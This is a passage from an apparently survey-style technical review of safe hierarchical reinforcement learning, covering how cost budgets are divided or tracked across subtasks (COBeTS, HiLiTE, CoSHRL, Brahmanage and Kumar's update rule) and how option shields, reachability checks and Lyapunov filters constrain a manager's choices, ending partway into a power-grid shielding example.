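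Hong and Williams prove that the search converges on the best deterministic plan if the planner solves every subtask exactly. Exact solutions take too long in practice, so in their experiments the planner accepted the approximate solution from the Lagrangian method. The proof of optimality then no longer applies, but the planner still returns only plans that meet the budget according to its model. This guarantee requires the true probabilities of every movement and of every locked door, but not a learned cost estimate.

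The test problem for the planner was the robot's evacuation from the burning six-room building. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.85, and each hazardous cell causes 50 units of damage. The baseline treated the building as a single problem with 18,644 states and solved it exactly with commercial optimisation software, taking between 127 and 405 seconds depending on the budget. After a fifth of that time, the hierarchical planner had a valid plan for all seven budgets, and its plans took at most 1.74% longer than the best possible ones. After half the time, the largest gap was 1.19%.

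These gaps are better evidence of speed than of how well the budget was divided. Raising the damage budget from 0.01 to 10 shortened the best evacuation only from 145.7 to 142.2. The best plan for the strictest budget would therefore have been within 2.5% of the best plan for the loosest, however badly it divided the larger budget. Each subtask also adds a dimension to the search over divisions, and this test does not show how well the search works with dozens of subtasks.

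### Passing on what is left

A planner that works while the robot moves can carry the unspent budget forward instead of dividing it in advance. COBeTS, the 2023 planner by Jamgochian and colleagues, works as follows:

1. At every time step, it subtracts the expected cost of the step from the remaining budget and divides the result by γ. The division is needed because the budget is a discounted total. With γ = 0.99, 2 units left now are worth 2.2 units ten steps later.
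2. At each decision point, it simulates sequences of options, scores each option by its reward minus λ times its cost, and adjusts λ by the Lagrangian rule, with the remaining budget as the limit.
3. It then picks the option with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost, including the cost of everything that follows, fits the remaining budget.

Adjusting λ leads the planner to safe options if search is unlimited, but it may not if the planner searches only a little. Jamgochian and colleagues prove that the planner meets the task's budget after any amount of search if every option keeps to the budget that the planner assigns when the option starts.

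This condition is demanding. In the two-subtask example, the risky way of doing A leaves 2 units, exactly what the careful way of doing B uses. If the careful way used 3, the robot would reach B with no option that fits the remaining budget. The proof assumes that the available options can always work with whatever is left, without showing how to avoid such a state. The planner also takes its costs from a simulator and from the robot's belief about where it is, so errors in either one cause errors in the budget.

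Jamgochian and colleagues also tested COBeTS on carbon storage and on a robot vacuum cleaner, against the same two planners without options. In the storage problem, the planner injects carbon dioxide into rock of uncertain shape with a leakage budget of one millionth. Over 10 simulations, COBeTS earned an average reward of 3.4 without leaks. The other planners earned 1.5, and one of them leaked ten times the budget on average, though that figure is very uncertain with so few runs. The vacuum cleaner had to work out its position and reach a goal without crossing a forbidden region, in one version by bumping into walls and in another with a laser sensor. Over 50 simulations of each version, COBeTS earned 5.7 and 5.2, while the other planners scored between −3.8 and −4.8 because they wandered without finding the goal. COBeTS had an average cost of at most 0.04 against a budget of 0.1. One of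 its options drove straight for the goal without regard to the forbidden region, so the low cost is due more to the search avoiding that option than to the proof.

### Why the exact remainder fails when outcomes are random

Tracking a budget by subtracting each cost from it can break the budget on average. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, explain why and propose a different quantity to track. Their method applies to a single policy that carries a budget δ as part of its state, and it has no manager or options.

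Some methods start from the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. Let $V_c^*(s)$ be this minimum from state $s$, and $Q_c^*(s,a)$ the minimum after taking action $a$ in $s$. The policy may take an action only if $Q_c^*(s,a) \le \delta$, where $\delta$ is the cost budget. The state-action pairs that pass this test form a budget-conditioned safety set, which grows as $\delta$ increases. The set doesn't depend on the reward, so a learner can estimate it beforehand and then maximise reward inside it without a Lagrange multiplier.

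Tracking the exact remaining budget works if both the environment and the policy are deterministic. An appendix to *Beyond Hard Constraints* proves that the policy then meets the total budget if and only if all its actions pass the test.

The evacuation robot shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose its damage budget is 0.3 and there is no discounting. Walking to the door causes no damage. With probability 0.1 the door is locked, and the only way out is a detour with a damage of 3. With probability 0.9 it is open, and the robot can leave without damage or take a quicker route with a damage of 0.3. The lowest expected damage is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so walking to the door passes the test. If the robot tracks its exact remaining budget, it still has 0.3 at the door. When the door is open, it uses the 0.3 on the quicker route. When the door is locked, it has to take the detour, which exceeds the budget.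 The expected damage is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.57, almost twice the budget.

The error is that the robot treats its luck as savings. The budget of 0.3 existed to pay for the detour on the one trip in ten that needs it, so none of it is free when the door is open. Brahmanage and Kumar instead update the budget with

$$\delta' = V_c^*(s') + \frac{\delta - Q_c^*(s,a)}{\gamma}$$

The new budget is the lowest possible cost of the rest of the trip from the state the robot actually reached, plus the slack it had before. In the example the slack is zero, so the budget becomes 3 if the door is locked and 0 if it is open. The expected damage is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, which equals the starting budget. With a starting budget of 0.5, the slack is 0.2, and the budgets become 3.2 and 0.2, whose expected value is 0.5.

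The same argument works for a manager if its workers no longer change. After an option $o$ that lasts $k$ steps, the update is

$$\delta' = V_c^*(s_{t+k}) + \frac{\delta - Q_c^*(s,o)}{\gamma^k}$$

where the minimum is over the options available to the manager. By the manager's cost equation, the expected cost inside the option plus the expected value of $\gamma^k \delta'$ is exactly δ.

Brahmanage and Kumar prove that any policy following their rule always has a permitted action, and that its expected total cost stays within the initial budget. The proof requires a budget at least as large as the lowest achievable average cost, and exact values of $V_c^*$ and $Q_c^*$. The rule can exclude some policies that would meet the budget. It also doesn't limit the cost of any single trip. When the door is locked, the robot incurs a cost of ten times the original budget while still following the rule.

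On a small grid with a known model, the method met the budget at every noise level for which a solution existed and earned almost as much reward as an exact solver. It was then tested on 38 standard tasks in which the learner has to estimate $V_c^*$ and $Q_c^*$ from a fixed set of recorded data. Its average cost was within the limit on every task, and it earned the highest reward of any safe method on 16. Each of the four baselines, which can also adapt to different budgets, exceeded the limit on some tasks. On one driving task the method's average cost was 0.94 of the limit with a standard deviation of 0.17, so some individual runs probably exceeded it. In a simulation built from records of ships in the Singapore Strait, the method reached the destination in 88% of trials and came too close to another ship in 26%, compared with 30% for the human captains.

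### Keeping the budget at the upper level

A designer can avoid dividing the budget among workers by leaving the whole constraint to the manager. Pankayaraj and Varakantham (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Hard Exploration Problems*, took this approach in HiLiTE. They rejected the alternative, in which the manager sends each worker a subgoal and a cost limit, for three reasons. The limit is a continuous number, so the manager would face infinitely many combinations of subgoal and limit. A worker with a distance-based intrinsic reward might stay away from its subgoal to save cost. Finally, the overall limit is hard to divide without being too strict or too loose.

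HiLiTE's manager learns two cost estimates for each state. The forward estimate $V_c(s)$ is the usual expected cost from $s$ to the end of the episode. The backward estimate $\overleftarrow{V}_c(s)$ is the expected cost from the start of the episode up to and including the call that begins in $s$. The manager requires

$$\overleftarrow{V}_c(s) + V_c(s) - V_c^{\text{worker}}(s) \le d$$

where $V_c^{\text{worker}}(s)$ is the worker's expected cost during the current call. Both estimates include that call, so the manager subtracts it once. If A has cost 8 and the manager is about to start B at a cost of 2, the sum is 10 + 2 − 2 = 10, which just meets the budget. The manager can thus apply a limit on the whole episode as a separate test in each state, without adding the budget to its state. Satija, Amortila and Pineau introduced this idea in 2020 for policies without a hierarchy.

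The test limits the average cost over all the ways of reaching a state. Suppose the robot arrives at B with an accumulated cost of 2 on half of its trips and 8 on the other half. The average is 5, so the manager may add another 5 and meet a budget of 10. The trips then have total costs of 7 and 13, and the manager can't tell at B which kind of trip it is on.

The manager learns the backward estimate from ordinary experience, which runs forwards in time. Pankayaraj and Varakantham prove that it can do so in a hierarchy, assuming that every call to a worker ends after a finite number of steps and that the states in which workers start follow a fixed mixture of the distributions that the manager's policies produce. They also assume that how long a call lasts is independent of where it ends, given the starting state and the subgoal. The evacuation robot breaks this assumption, since a locked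 door both delays it and sends it elsewhere. They rely on the 2020 work for the safety guarantee, and acknowledge that the guarantee needs accurate forward and backward estimates, which are harder to learn in long tasks with several stages.

The worker has no budget. It maximises its intrinsic reward, which it earns only on reaching its subgoal, minus λ times its expected cost. On the grid with the wet patch, if reaching (6,0) earns 1 and there is no discounting, the dry route scores 1 and the straight route scores 1 − 2λ, so the worker prefers the dry route for any positive λ. With the distance-based reward, the straight route scored 16 points more than the dry one, so λ would have to exceed 8. But λ can also be too high. If the only way to a subgoal had a cost of 2, a worker with λ above 0.5 would score higher by not going.

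Because λ is the same for every call, the manager cannot have the worker take more risk on subgoal A than on subgoal B. It can use its budget only through its choice of subgoals. For example, in a maze where collecting a key raises the final reward from 1,000 to 5,000, the manager decides whether the larger reward justifies the cost of getting the key.

The main experiments used that maze and two other environments, all with pits or puddles that have a cost of 10 per visit. The baselines were a hierarchy without constraints and two constrained methods without a hierarchy. One constrained method used backward estimates, and the other used Lyapunov functions, which are another way to turn a total limit into a test for each state. In the maze, with limits of 60 and 90, both constrained baselines stayed within the limit but earned much less reward than HiLiTE, which almost matched the unconstrained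 hierarchy. In a four-room grid with a limit of 30, only HiLiTE met the limit, and it earned as much as the unconstrained hierarchy. In a puddle world with continuous positions, HiLiTE was the only constrained method that kept reaching the goal within the limit.

None of the baselines combined a hierarchy with a constraint, so the results can't separate the benefit of backward estimates from the benefit of having subgoals. A hierarchy with a plain Lagrange multiplier on the manager might have done as well.

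### Planning a route from the worker's cost estimates

The method of Lu and colleagues, CoSHRL, also leaves the budget to the upper level but replaces the learned manager with a search. They first train a worker to travel between random pairs of nearby states. The worker loses 1 point per step, so its value function measures the length of the route. It ignores cost when it chooses actions, but it learns the full probability distribution of the cost between any two nearby states. The search then builds a tree of waypoints from the start towards the goal:

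1. Sample a new point close to the tree.
2. For each nearby point in the tree, combine the cost distribution of the path so far with that of the new segment. Reject the connection if the total breaks the limit.
3. Connect the new point through the shortest path that passes, and reroute its neighbours if the new point gives them a shorter valid path.
4. Record any path that reaches the goal, and keep sampling to look for a shorter one.

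The worker then follows the waypoints. Because the limit enters only during the search, a user can change it without any retraining.

Knowing the whole distribution of costs makes it possible to limit bad outcomes as well as the average. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at level α is the average cost of the worst fraction α of outcomes, so at α = 1 it is the average of all outcomes. If nine trips in ten on a route have no cost and the tenth has a cost of 50, the average is 5 but the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 50. The route would meet a limit of 10 on the average but not on the CVaR.

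Lu and colleagues prove that every path the search returns meets the limit, and that the search finds the best such path as the number of samples grows. The proof assumes that the worker's value function gives the true shortest distance and that paths close to the best one have almost the same cost. It also takes the learned cost distributions as given, so it shows that the plan is safe according to the worker's estimates but does not cover errors in them. Lu and colleagues also rely on the worker reaching each waypoint with high probability.

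The search also requires the costs of different segments to be independent, because it adds them by convolution. Suppose each of two segments has a 10% chance of a cost of 10. If the segments are independent, the CVaR of the total at α = 0.1 is 11. If both costs depend on whether the floor is wet that day, the bad outcomes coincide and the CVaR is 20. The search calculates 11 in both cases, so with a limit of 12 it would accept the path either way.

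In a simulated maze with hazardous areas, Lu and colleagues set cost limits of 4, 7 and 10. The worker reached the goal in nearly every trial, and 4%, 6% and 6% of trips, respectively, exceeded the limit. Two constrained methods without a hierarchy almost never reached the goal. Lu and colleagues then made the cost of each hazardous step random (0, 1 or 2) and limited the conditional value at risk (CVaR) to 10 at three CVaR levels, with 100 runs at each. The baseline, SORB, plans over a graph of stored states and ignores cost.

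| Planner | Outcomes the limit covers | Their average cost (limit 10) | Trips with a cost above 10 | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSHRL | worst 90% | 8.5 | 16% | 47.8 |
| CoSHRL | worst 50% | 9.2 | 11% | 48.6 |
| CoSHRL | worst 10% | 12.1 | 7% | 48.6 |
| SORB | no limit | – | 30.5% | 53.0 |

Applying the limit to the worst 10% of trips instead of the worst 90% more than halved the share of expensive trips and lengthened the path by less than 2%. But the strictest version exceeded its limit. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the worker's representation of cost, which uses a fixed set of values and cuts off the long tail that a strict limit depends on. The costs of hazardous steps in the maze are independent, so the experiment doesn't test costs that share a cause.

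Another experiment used a navigation task built from the video game Doom, where the robot sees only camera images. With cost limits of 0, 4 and 8, the method reached the goal in more than 95% of trials and exceeded the limit on 2%, 4% and 5% of trips, respectively.

### Removing risky connections or sharing a budget

Planning over a worker's learned estimates has since become a common design, but only some of the later methods keep a budget. *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Parimi and Williams, 2025) trains a safe worker, uses its value functions to estimate the distance and risk between states, and removes the risky connections from a graph before planning on it. Feng's doctoral thesis, *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2025), reports that planning subgoals for a safe worker cut risk by up to 74.2% in two-dimensional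 navigation and up to 49.3% with camera images, with equal or better success rates. *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser* (2026) also removes unsafe transitions from a high-level graph, then fills in the short stretches between the remaining states with a diffusion model, which generates a trajectory by gradually removing noise.

Removing connections is simple, but it limits the cost of each connection, not the total cost. In the two-subtask example, a threshold of 5 removes both risky ways and leaves a reward of 9, the same as an even split. A threshold of 8 keeps both and allows a total cost of 16.

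Parimi and Williams (2025), in *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation*, make this objection to their own earlier approach and bring back a shared budget. They divide it among several robots that move at the same time, which poses the same problem as dividing it among subtasks. Their planner keeps every connection. For each robot, it searches for the shortest path whose total estimated risk fits the robot's share. When a robot finds no path, the planner changes the shares using one of two rules. EQUIRIS takes unused budget from other robots. WALRIS puts a weight on risk, and each robot takes the path that minimises length plus weight times risk. It raises the weight if the robots together exceed the budget and lowers it if they don't.

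The experiments covered 1,500 problems with 5 or 10 robots in a two-dimensional map and four realistic indoor scenes. The baselines were a planner that removes risky connections, one that puts a fixed weight on risk, and one that approximates all the best trade-offs between distance and risk. When each robot had a fixed equal share of the budget, the planner solved no problems at any budget. With reallocation, success was close to 100% except at the tightest budgets, where EQUIRIS fell to 74% on the two-dimensional map and 76% in the indoor scenes, while WALRIS held up better. The starting split made little difference as long as the planner could change it.

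Neither rule is guaranteed to find a valid division when one exists. EQUIRIS tries a single transfer and stops if it fails, and WALRIS tries only a few nearby shares at each price. The reported risk is the sum of the learned estimates along the planned paths, so it shows that the plans met the budget according to those estimates but would not reveal errors in them.

### How errors in cost estimates build up

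Small errors in estimated cost matter more to a manager than to a worker because they add up over calls. If a worker's critic underestimates the cost of each call by 0.5, a manager that makes 20 calls and expects to use exactly its budget will exceed it by 10.

Searching makes the problem worse, even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose that every available route has a true cost of 11, the limit is 10, and the estimation errors are spread evenly between -2 and 2. About a quarter of the routes then appear to cost less than 10. The planner chooses only from those, so every plan it accepts exceeds the limit. The more routes it considers, the more likely it is to find one whose estimate is low enough to pass. Any manager that selects plans using learned cost estimates faces this risk, including those of HiLiTE, CoSHRL and Parimi and Williams. The risk is greatest when the budget is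 tight, since the best plan usually uses nearly all of it. Feng found a similar weakness in constrained learners without a hierarchy. Because each update seeks the highest possible task reward, they tend to fail close to the limit, where scarce data makes their cost estimates unreliable.

Subtracting real costs from the budget can reveal that the critic underestimates them, but Brahmanage and Kumar's rule can't, because it computes the new budget from the critic alone. Suppose a manager has a budget of 10 for 20 calls, and its critic estimates a cost of 0.5 per call when the true cost is 1. If the manager subtracts real costs, it has 9 left after one call, which is less than the 9.5 its critic estimates for the other 19 calls. Brahmanage and Kumar's rule would set the budget to 9.5 after the first call and let the manager finish all 20 calls at a total cost of 20. A designer who uses their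 rule to handle randomness therefore also needs a separate record of real costs to detect a wrong critic.

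## How do shields and reachability checks filter a manager's choices?

A shield checks choices one at a time and blocks, replaces or makes less likely any it classifies as unsafe, whereas a cost budget limits the total harm in an episode without ruling out any particular choice. The first shields in reinforcement learning filtered single actions. Filtering a manager's choices is harder because the shield must predict everything the worker will do before the manager chooses again.

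### Shields for single actions

A shield for single actions sits between the policy and the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) cites Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) as early work on the idea. Alshiekh and colleagues derived a shield from a rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never enter a wet cell". The shield guaranteed that the rule would hold if the rule and the model of the environment were accurate. The 2026 paper also draws on a 2025 review by Könighofer and colleagues for the general pattern, in which the policy learns to earn reward and a separate component enforces the constraint while the system runs.

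*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a toolkit of this kind that uses a model to compute the risk of every action in every state, then gives the learner a list of the actions whose risk is below a threshold. In a grid world where the agent can slip into lava, shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 kept the agent at a distance from the lava and allowed only a few violations. An agent without a shield learned to earn a reasonable reward but committed violations throughout training.

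Other shields work without a model of the environment. Probabilistic logic shielding (PLS), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small program of safety rules to compute the probability that a proposed action is safe, given the sensor readings. PLS then multiplies the policy's probability for each action by this safety probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. It looks only one step ahead, or a few at most, which is enough for a robot that can stop immediately at the edge of the wet patch but not for one that slides.

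### Filtering options and subgoals

A shield that filters options must check the states an option passes through as well as its endpoints, just as counting costs requires. It also has fewer chances to correct a mistake, because it may not act again until the option ends, while an action-level shield checks again at the next step.

A shield on options can keep the robot out of trouble earlier than a shield on actions. While the robot is still at (0,0), where the way round is short, the option shield can remove an option that runs through the water. An action shield stops the robot at the water's edge and leaves the policy to find another route one move at a time.

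A subgoal specifies where the worker should go but not how to get there. Gorbov and colleagues found that a manager that learns to choose subgoals in safe regions may choose ones the worker can't reach, such as a point behind an obstacle. The worker then has to find a long way round by itself. They therefore added the manager's cost critic, which estimates what will happen on the way.

### Probabilistic option shielding

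Ascari and colleagues extend PLS from actions to options. Their method, probabilistic option shielding (POS), defines the safety of an option as the expected product of the safety probabilities of its steps:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=0}^{T_o-1} P(\text{safe} \mid s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $T_o$ is the number of steps the option takes, and the expectation is over all the ways the option could unfold from state $s$. An option with 20 steps, each 99% safe, is about 82% safe.

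Multiplying the steps' safety probabilities gives the right probability for the whole option only if the steps are independent once the path is known. Suppose the safety of ten steps depends only on whether one street is open, and the chance that it is open is 0.9. The option is then 90% safe, but the product is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so in this case the shield is too cautious.

The manager can't compute the expectation directly without a model of the environment, but the definition has a recursive form:

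$$P(\text{safe} \mid s,o) = \mathbb{E}_{a,s'}\Bigl[P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\,\bigl(\beta_o(s') + (1-\beta_o(s'))\,P(\text{safe} \mid s',o)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $\beta_o(s')$ is the probability that the option stops on reaching $s'$. If the option stops, only the safety of the current step counts. If it continues, that safety is multiplied by the safety of the rest of the option. For example, take an option that runs from (1,0) to (4,0), where faulty sensors put the chance of a dry cell at 0.9 for (2,0) and 0.8 for (3,0). The last move is certain to be safe, so the option's safety is 1 from (3,0), 0.8 from (2,0) and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from (1,0).

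Ascari and colleagues prove that this recursion has exactly one solution if there is a number $N$ such that every run of the option ends within $N$ steps. Suppose we guess a safety value between 0 and 1 for each state and apply the right-hand side of the equation repeatedly. Each application accounts for one more step of the option's actual behaviour, so after $k$ applications the initial guess affects the result only through runs that last longer than $k$ steps. No run lasts longer than $N$ steps, so after $N$ applications every initial guess gives the same answer.

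The proof needs no discount factor because the recursion stops when the option ends. If the option's length has no limit, the equation may have more than one solution. For an option that circles forever on dry ground, the equation only requires every state on the circle to have the same safety value, so both 0 and 1 satisfy it.

### Learning option safety from single steps

POS learns a safety critic $\hat{P}$ from observed transitions. After each step of an option, it computes a target

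$$y_t = P(\text{safe} \mid s_t,a_t)\,\bigl[\beta_o(s_{t+1}) + (1-\beta_o(s_{t+1}))\,\hat{P}(\text{safe} \mid s_{t+1},o)\bigr]$$

and moves $\hat{P}(\text{safe} \mid s_t,o)$ part of the way towards it. If the current step is 0.9 safe, the option continues, and the critic estimates 0.8 for the rest, the target is 0.72. With an old estimate of 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, the new estimate is 0.522. The first factor comes from the PLS program, which has already computed it, so learning requires no extra logical inference.

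The safety of an option doesn't depend on which options the manager prefers, so a designer can train the critic in advance on transitions from any manager, or train it alongside the manager. As with a cost critic, this requires the workers to be fixed.

The shield then applies the PLS rule to the manager's probabilities $\Pi(o \mid s)$:

$$\Pi^{+}(o \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,o)\,\Pi(o \mid s)}{\sum_{o'} P(\text{safe} \mid s,o')\,\Pi(o' \mid s)}$$

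A single action is an option that lasts one step, so the action-level shield is a special case.

### The LogiCity experiments

Ascari and colleagues tested POS in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The agent starts at a fixed cell and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a fixed goal. At the start of each episode, a coin flip decides whether it is school time. If it is, pedestrians occupy cells on the shortest route. The manager has four options, each taking the agent to the next intersection in one compass direction.

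The Large Map has 43 × 43 cells, eight pedestrians and a military zone that is always forbidden, so the safe route requires a long detour. The Stochastic Map has 23 × 23 cells, three pedestrians and no military zone, but at each step there is a 30% chance that the agent repeats its previous move instead of the one it chose. An agent that tries to stop next to a pedestrian may therefore fail to stop.

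All methods trained for 500,000 steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, using 10 random seeds. Two baselines chose single actions, one without a shield and one with PLS. The other three chose options, one with no safety mechanism, one with a fixed penalty for each violation and one with a Lagrange multiplier. The table shows how much POS reduced total violations during training, for the comparisons that Ascari and colleagues report as percentages.

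| Map | Baseline | POS, critic trained in advance | POS, critic trained alongside the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Options, no safety mechanism | near-zero violations | 87% fewer |
| Large | Options, Lagrange multiplier | near-zero violations | 83% fewer |
| Stochastic | Options, Lagrange multiplier | 99% fewer | 80% fewer |
| Stochastic | Options, fixed penalty | 99% fewer | 79% fewer |
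| Stochastic | Single actions, PLS | 98% fewer | 75% fewer |

On the Large Map, only POS and the two baselines in the table consistently reached the goal. The other methods, including PLS on single actions, had few violations but never learned the task. On the Stochastic Map, every method learned a nearly optimal policy.

The results for the critic trained alongside the manager are the better measure of safety during learning. Training a critic in advance requires transitions, and the violation counts appear to cover only the manager's own training, not the collection of those transitions. In tuning runs on the Large Map, the chosen Lagrangian manager had about 770 violations, so an 83% reduction would leave roughly 130. Raising the Lagrange multiplier faster, which penalizes violations more heavily, cut them to about 200 in the same tuning runs, but the manager then stopped reaching the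 goal.

The experiments were not a demanding test of the shield, because an episode ended with no reward as soon as the agent broke a rule, which gave even a manager without a safety mechanism a reason to learn safe routes. A harder test would be a task in which a violation leads to a faster route and the episode continues. Ascari and colleagues also assumed that the designer supplies the options, that the safety rules are correct and that the sensors have no noise. With perfect sensors, the PLS program rates each step as either safe or unsafe. If the pedestrians also stay in place and moves succeed as chosen, as on the Large Map, every option has a safety of exactly 0 or 1, and reweighting by an accurate critic has the same effect as blocking the unsafe options.

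### Two limits of option shielding

Reweighting blocks an option only if its safety is exactly 0. Suppose the manager picks an option with safety 0.2 with probability 0.9 and a fully safe one with probability 0.1. The weights are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.10, so the shielded manager picks the risky option with probability 0.18/0.28, or 64%. The chance of a violation falls only from 72% to 51%. To get the risky option below 5%, the manager would have to pick the safe option at least 79% of the time before reweighting. Further training may lead to this, but the shield does not guarantee it.

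The product also stops when the option ends. In the recursion, a stopping option contributes a factor of 1, as if everything after the handover state were safe. Suppose option A is 100% safe but ends in a state where the best next option is only 10% safe, while option B is 90% safe and ends in a state where a 100% safe option is available. If the manager gives A and B equal probability, the shield raises A's probability to 0.5/0.95, or 53%. Over two decisions, however, choosing A and then the safest next option is 10% safe, while doing the same with B is 90% safe.

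Replacing the factor of 1 with the safety of the best next option would correct this. A would then get a weight of 0.1 and B a weight of 0.9, so the manager would choose A only 10% of the time. The shield would then estimate whether the robot can stay safe from the handover state onwards, which is what reachability analysis determines.

### Reachability filters

Reachability analysis uses the reachability value, the worst violation from a state onwards. In *Safe Score Matching*, Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) measure violations with a function $h(s)$ that is positive when state $s$ breaks the rule, and write $V_h^*(s)$ for the lowest reachability value that any policy can achieve. The feasible region is the set of states where $V_h^*(s) \le 0$, from which some policy can obey the rule forever.

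The feasible region is smaller than the set of states that are safe now. A robot that moves towards the water at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. At a distance of 1 metre it is still dry but outside the feasible region, because it can't avoid getting wet.

In a deterministic environment, a filter for options can use the recursion

$$Q_h^*(s,o) = \max\bigl\{\text{largest } h \text{ during } o,\; V_h^*(s')\bigr\}, \qquad V_h^*(s) = \min_{o} Q_h^*(s,o)$$

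where $s'$ is the handover state. This adapts the equation that Li and colleagues give for single actions. The filter accepts an option only if $Q_h^*(s,o) \le 0$. It takes the minimum over later options, and not the maximum over the options that the manager might choose, because it will also remove unsafe options at later decision points. Any option that passes ends in a state where at least one further option passes.

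The minimum in $V_h^*$ must cover the choices that are actually available. If the designer computes it over single actions, the filter may approve a handover state that a careful sequence of moves could escape, but where a manager whose options all cross the water would be trapped.

When outcomes are random, asking for no risk at all would rule out too much. Ganai, Gong and colleagues, in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), point out that even the safest policy has some chance of a violation from a large share of states. They estimate the probability $\phi(s)$ of ever reaching an unsafe state:

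$$\phi(s) = \max\bigl\{\mathbb{1}[s \text{ is unsafe}],\; \mathbb{E}\,\phi(s')\bigr\}$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[s \text{ is unsafe}]$ is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. Taking the maximum after an average works here because a state is either safe or unsafe, but it gave a wrong answer when cost measured the depth of the water. A filter could then limit $\phi$ to, say, 1%.

These values are exact only when the environment is known. Li and colleagues learn them from data and say that the learned values do not guarantee safety by themselves, so they test the trained policy in experiments.

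### Accepting only subgoals that the worker can reach safely

A filter for subgoals must also account for how the worker moves. One way to do this is to learn a Lyapunov function $V(s)$, which is 0 at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step the worker takes. Because $V$ only falls, a worker that starts in the region where $V$ is below some constant $C$ stays in that region. The region is called a region of attraction, and it is invariant for the worker as long as the target stays the same. If it contains the worker's current state and no hazard, the subgoal is safe to pursue, whatever path the worker takes inside it.

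On the grid with the wet patch, suppose that the worker's straight-line distance to its target always decreases, so $V$ can be that distance. The smallest region that contains the robot is then a disc centered on the target, with the robot on its edge. From (0,0), the disc for the target (6,0) covers the patch, so the filter rejects that target. The filter also rejects the step from (1,2) to (2,2), although both cells are dry, because the disc around (2,2) with radius 1 touches the wet cell (2,1). The robot has to pass the patch at y = 3 instead of y = 2, which takes 12 steps instead of 10.

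Xiong, Agarwal and Jagannathan (2022), in *HiSaRL*, apply this idea to a planner that sets a series of subgoals and a learned worker that pursues them. The planner rejects a subgoal if the nearest obstacle lies inside the region of attraction around it. The remaining regions overlap, and a runtime shield uses them as follows:

1. While the robot is in the region around its last subgoal or the next one, the worker heads for the next subgoal.
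2. If the robot leaves the region around its last subgoal without entering the next one, the worker heads back to the last subgoal.

The shield needs no separate backup policy because the worker can recover by pursuing a different target. But the robot is already outside both regions when it turns back. This excursion should be short if the Lyapunov function also decreases just outside the region, but the obstacle check covers only the space inside the regions.

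The learned function broke the Lyapunov conditions on 0% to 0.3% of test transitions, depending on the training run. Xiong and colleagues also tested the shield against an attacker who disturbed the robot's inputs, in a corridor where the robot would hit a cat if it deviated by more than 30 centimetres. The deviation stayed below 15 centimetres when the attacker did not disturb the Lyapunov function. The first collision came when the attacker disturbed 60% of the steps by 4 centimetres and also disturbed the Lyapunov function. In the slides for the same work, they report far fewer violations with the shield than with the worker alone, over 1,000 simulations on four tasks that included merging and changing lanes. They say the method offers no verifiable guarantee because it does not use a model of the robot's dynamics.

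A later method by an overlapping team, which other papers call Lyapunov-RRT, chooses the target again at every step. In *Model-free Neural Lyapunov Control for Safe Robot Navigation*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) train the worker and its Lyapunov function together on an empty map. A planner called RRT then finds a path of waypoints by growing a tree of random points from the start to the goal. At each step, the runtime monitor considers several targets on the line between two waypoints. For each target, it finds the smallest region of attraction that contains the robot and draws a circle around that region. It discards any target whose circle touches a hazard, then gives the worker the remaining target with the largest circle, because small regions make the robot slow.

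They tested four simulated robots, from a simple sweeper to a four-legged machine, on maps with 8, 32 and 128 hazards. The main comparison used the same planner with a worker that had learned to avoid hazards through a penalty in its reward. On the largest map, the results over 100 episodes per robot were:

| Robot | Collisions, Lyapunov-RRT | Collisions, penalty-trained worker | Goals reached, Lyapunov-RRT | Goals reached, penalty-trained worker |
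|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeper | 3 | 83 | 97 | 15 |
| Point | 6 | 45 | 94 | 9 |
| Car | 2 | 98 | 98 | 2 |
| Four-legged | 8 | 44 | 92 | 10 |

Across all three maps, Lyapunov-RRT collided in 0 to 8 of every 100 episodes, while the planner with the penalty-trained worker collided in 8 to 98. The two workers were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the filter. Lyapunov-RRT's remaining collisions probably come from errors in what the system learned. Depending on the robot, between 0.3% and 2.9% of sampled transitions broke the Lyapunov conditions, and the size of each circle came from a numerical search that can miss the widest point of a region.

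The filter usually slowed the robots down. On the largest map, the four-legged robot needed an average of 881 steps to reach the goal, compared with 505 for the penalty-trained worker when it succeeded. *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals* also compared its method with Lyapunov-RRT and reported that Lyapunov-RRT leaves fewer safe zones to move through, which makes the goal harder to reach. The detour at y = 3 has the same cause. A region of attraction covers every place the worker might go, including places it would rarely visit.

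### A shield under a learned policy: the power grid

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) combines a hierarchy with a shield that acts at the lower level. A learned policy proposes an action for the grid, such as disconnecting a line, and the shield simulates one step ahead. If the simulation shows any line above 98% of its thermal limit, the shield blocks the action and the system does nothing instead.

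In Malik's equations, the learned policy proposes an action at every time step, so the shield checks single actions, not options or subgoals. Malik still describes the policy as a high-level one that reasons over long horizons. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly uses "hierarchical" for a task policy with a safety monitor beneath it. Such a system need not have a manager that commits to a choice for several steps.

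In a stress test, Malik disabled a line in a small simulated grid and measured how many of 200 steps the system survived, averaged over 20 episodes.

| System | Steps survived | Peak line load (limit 1) | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
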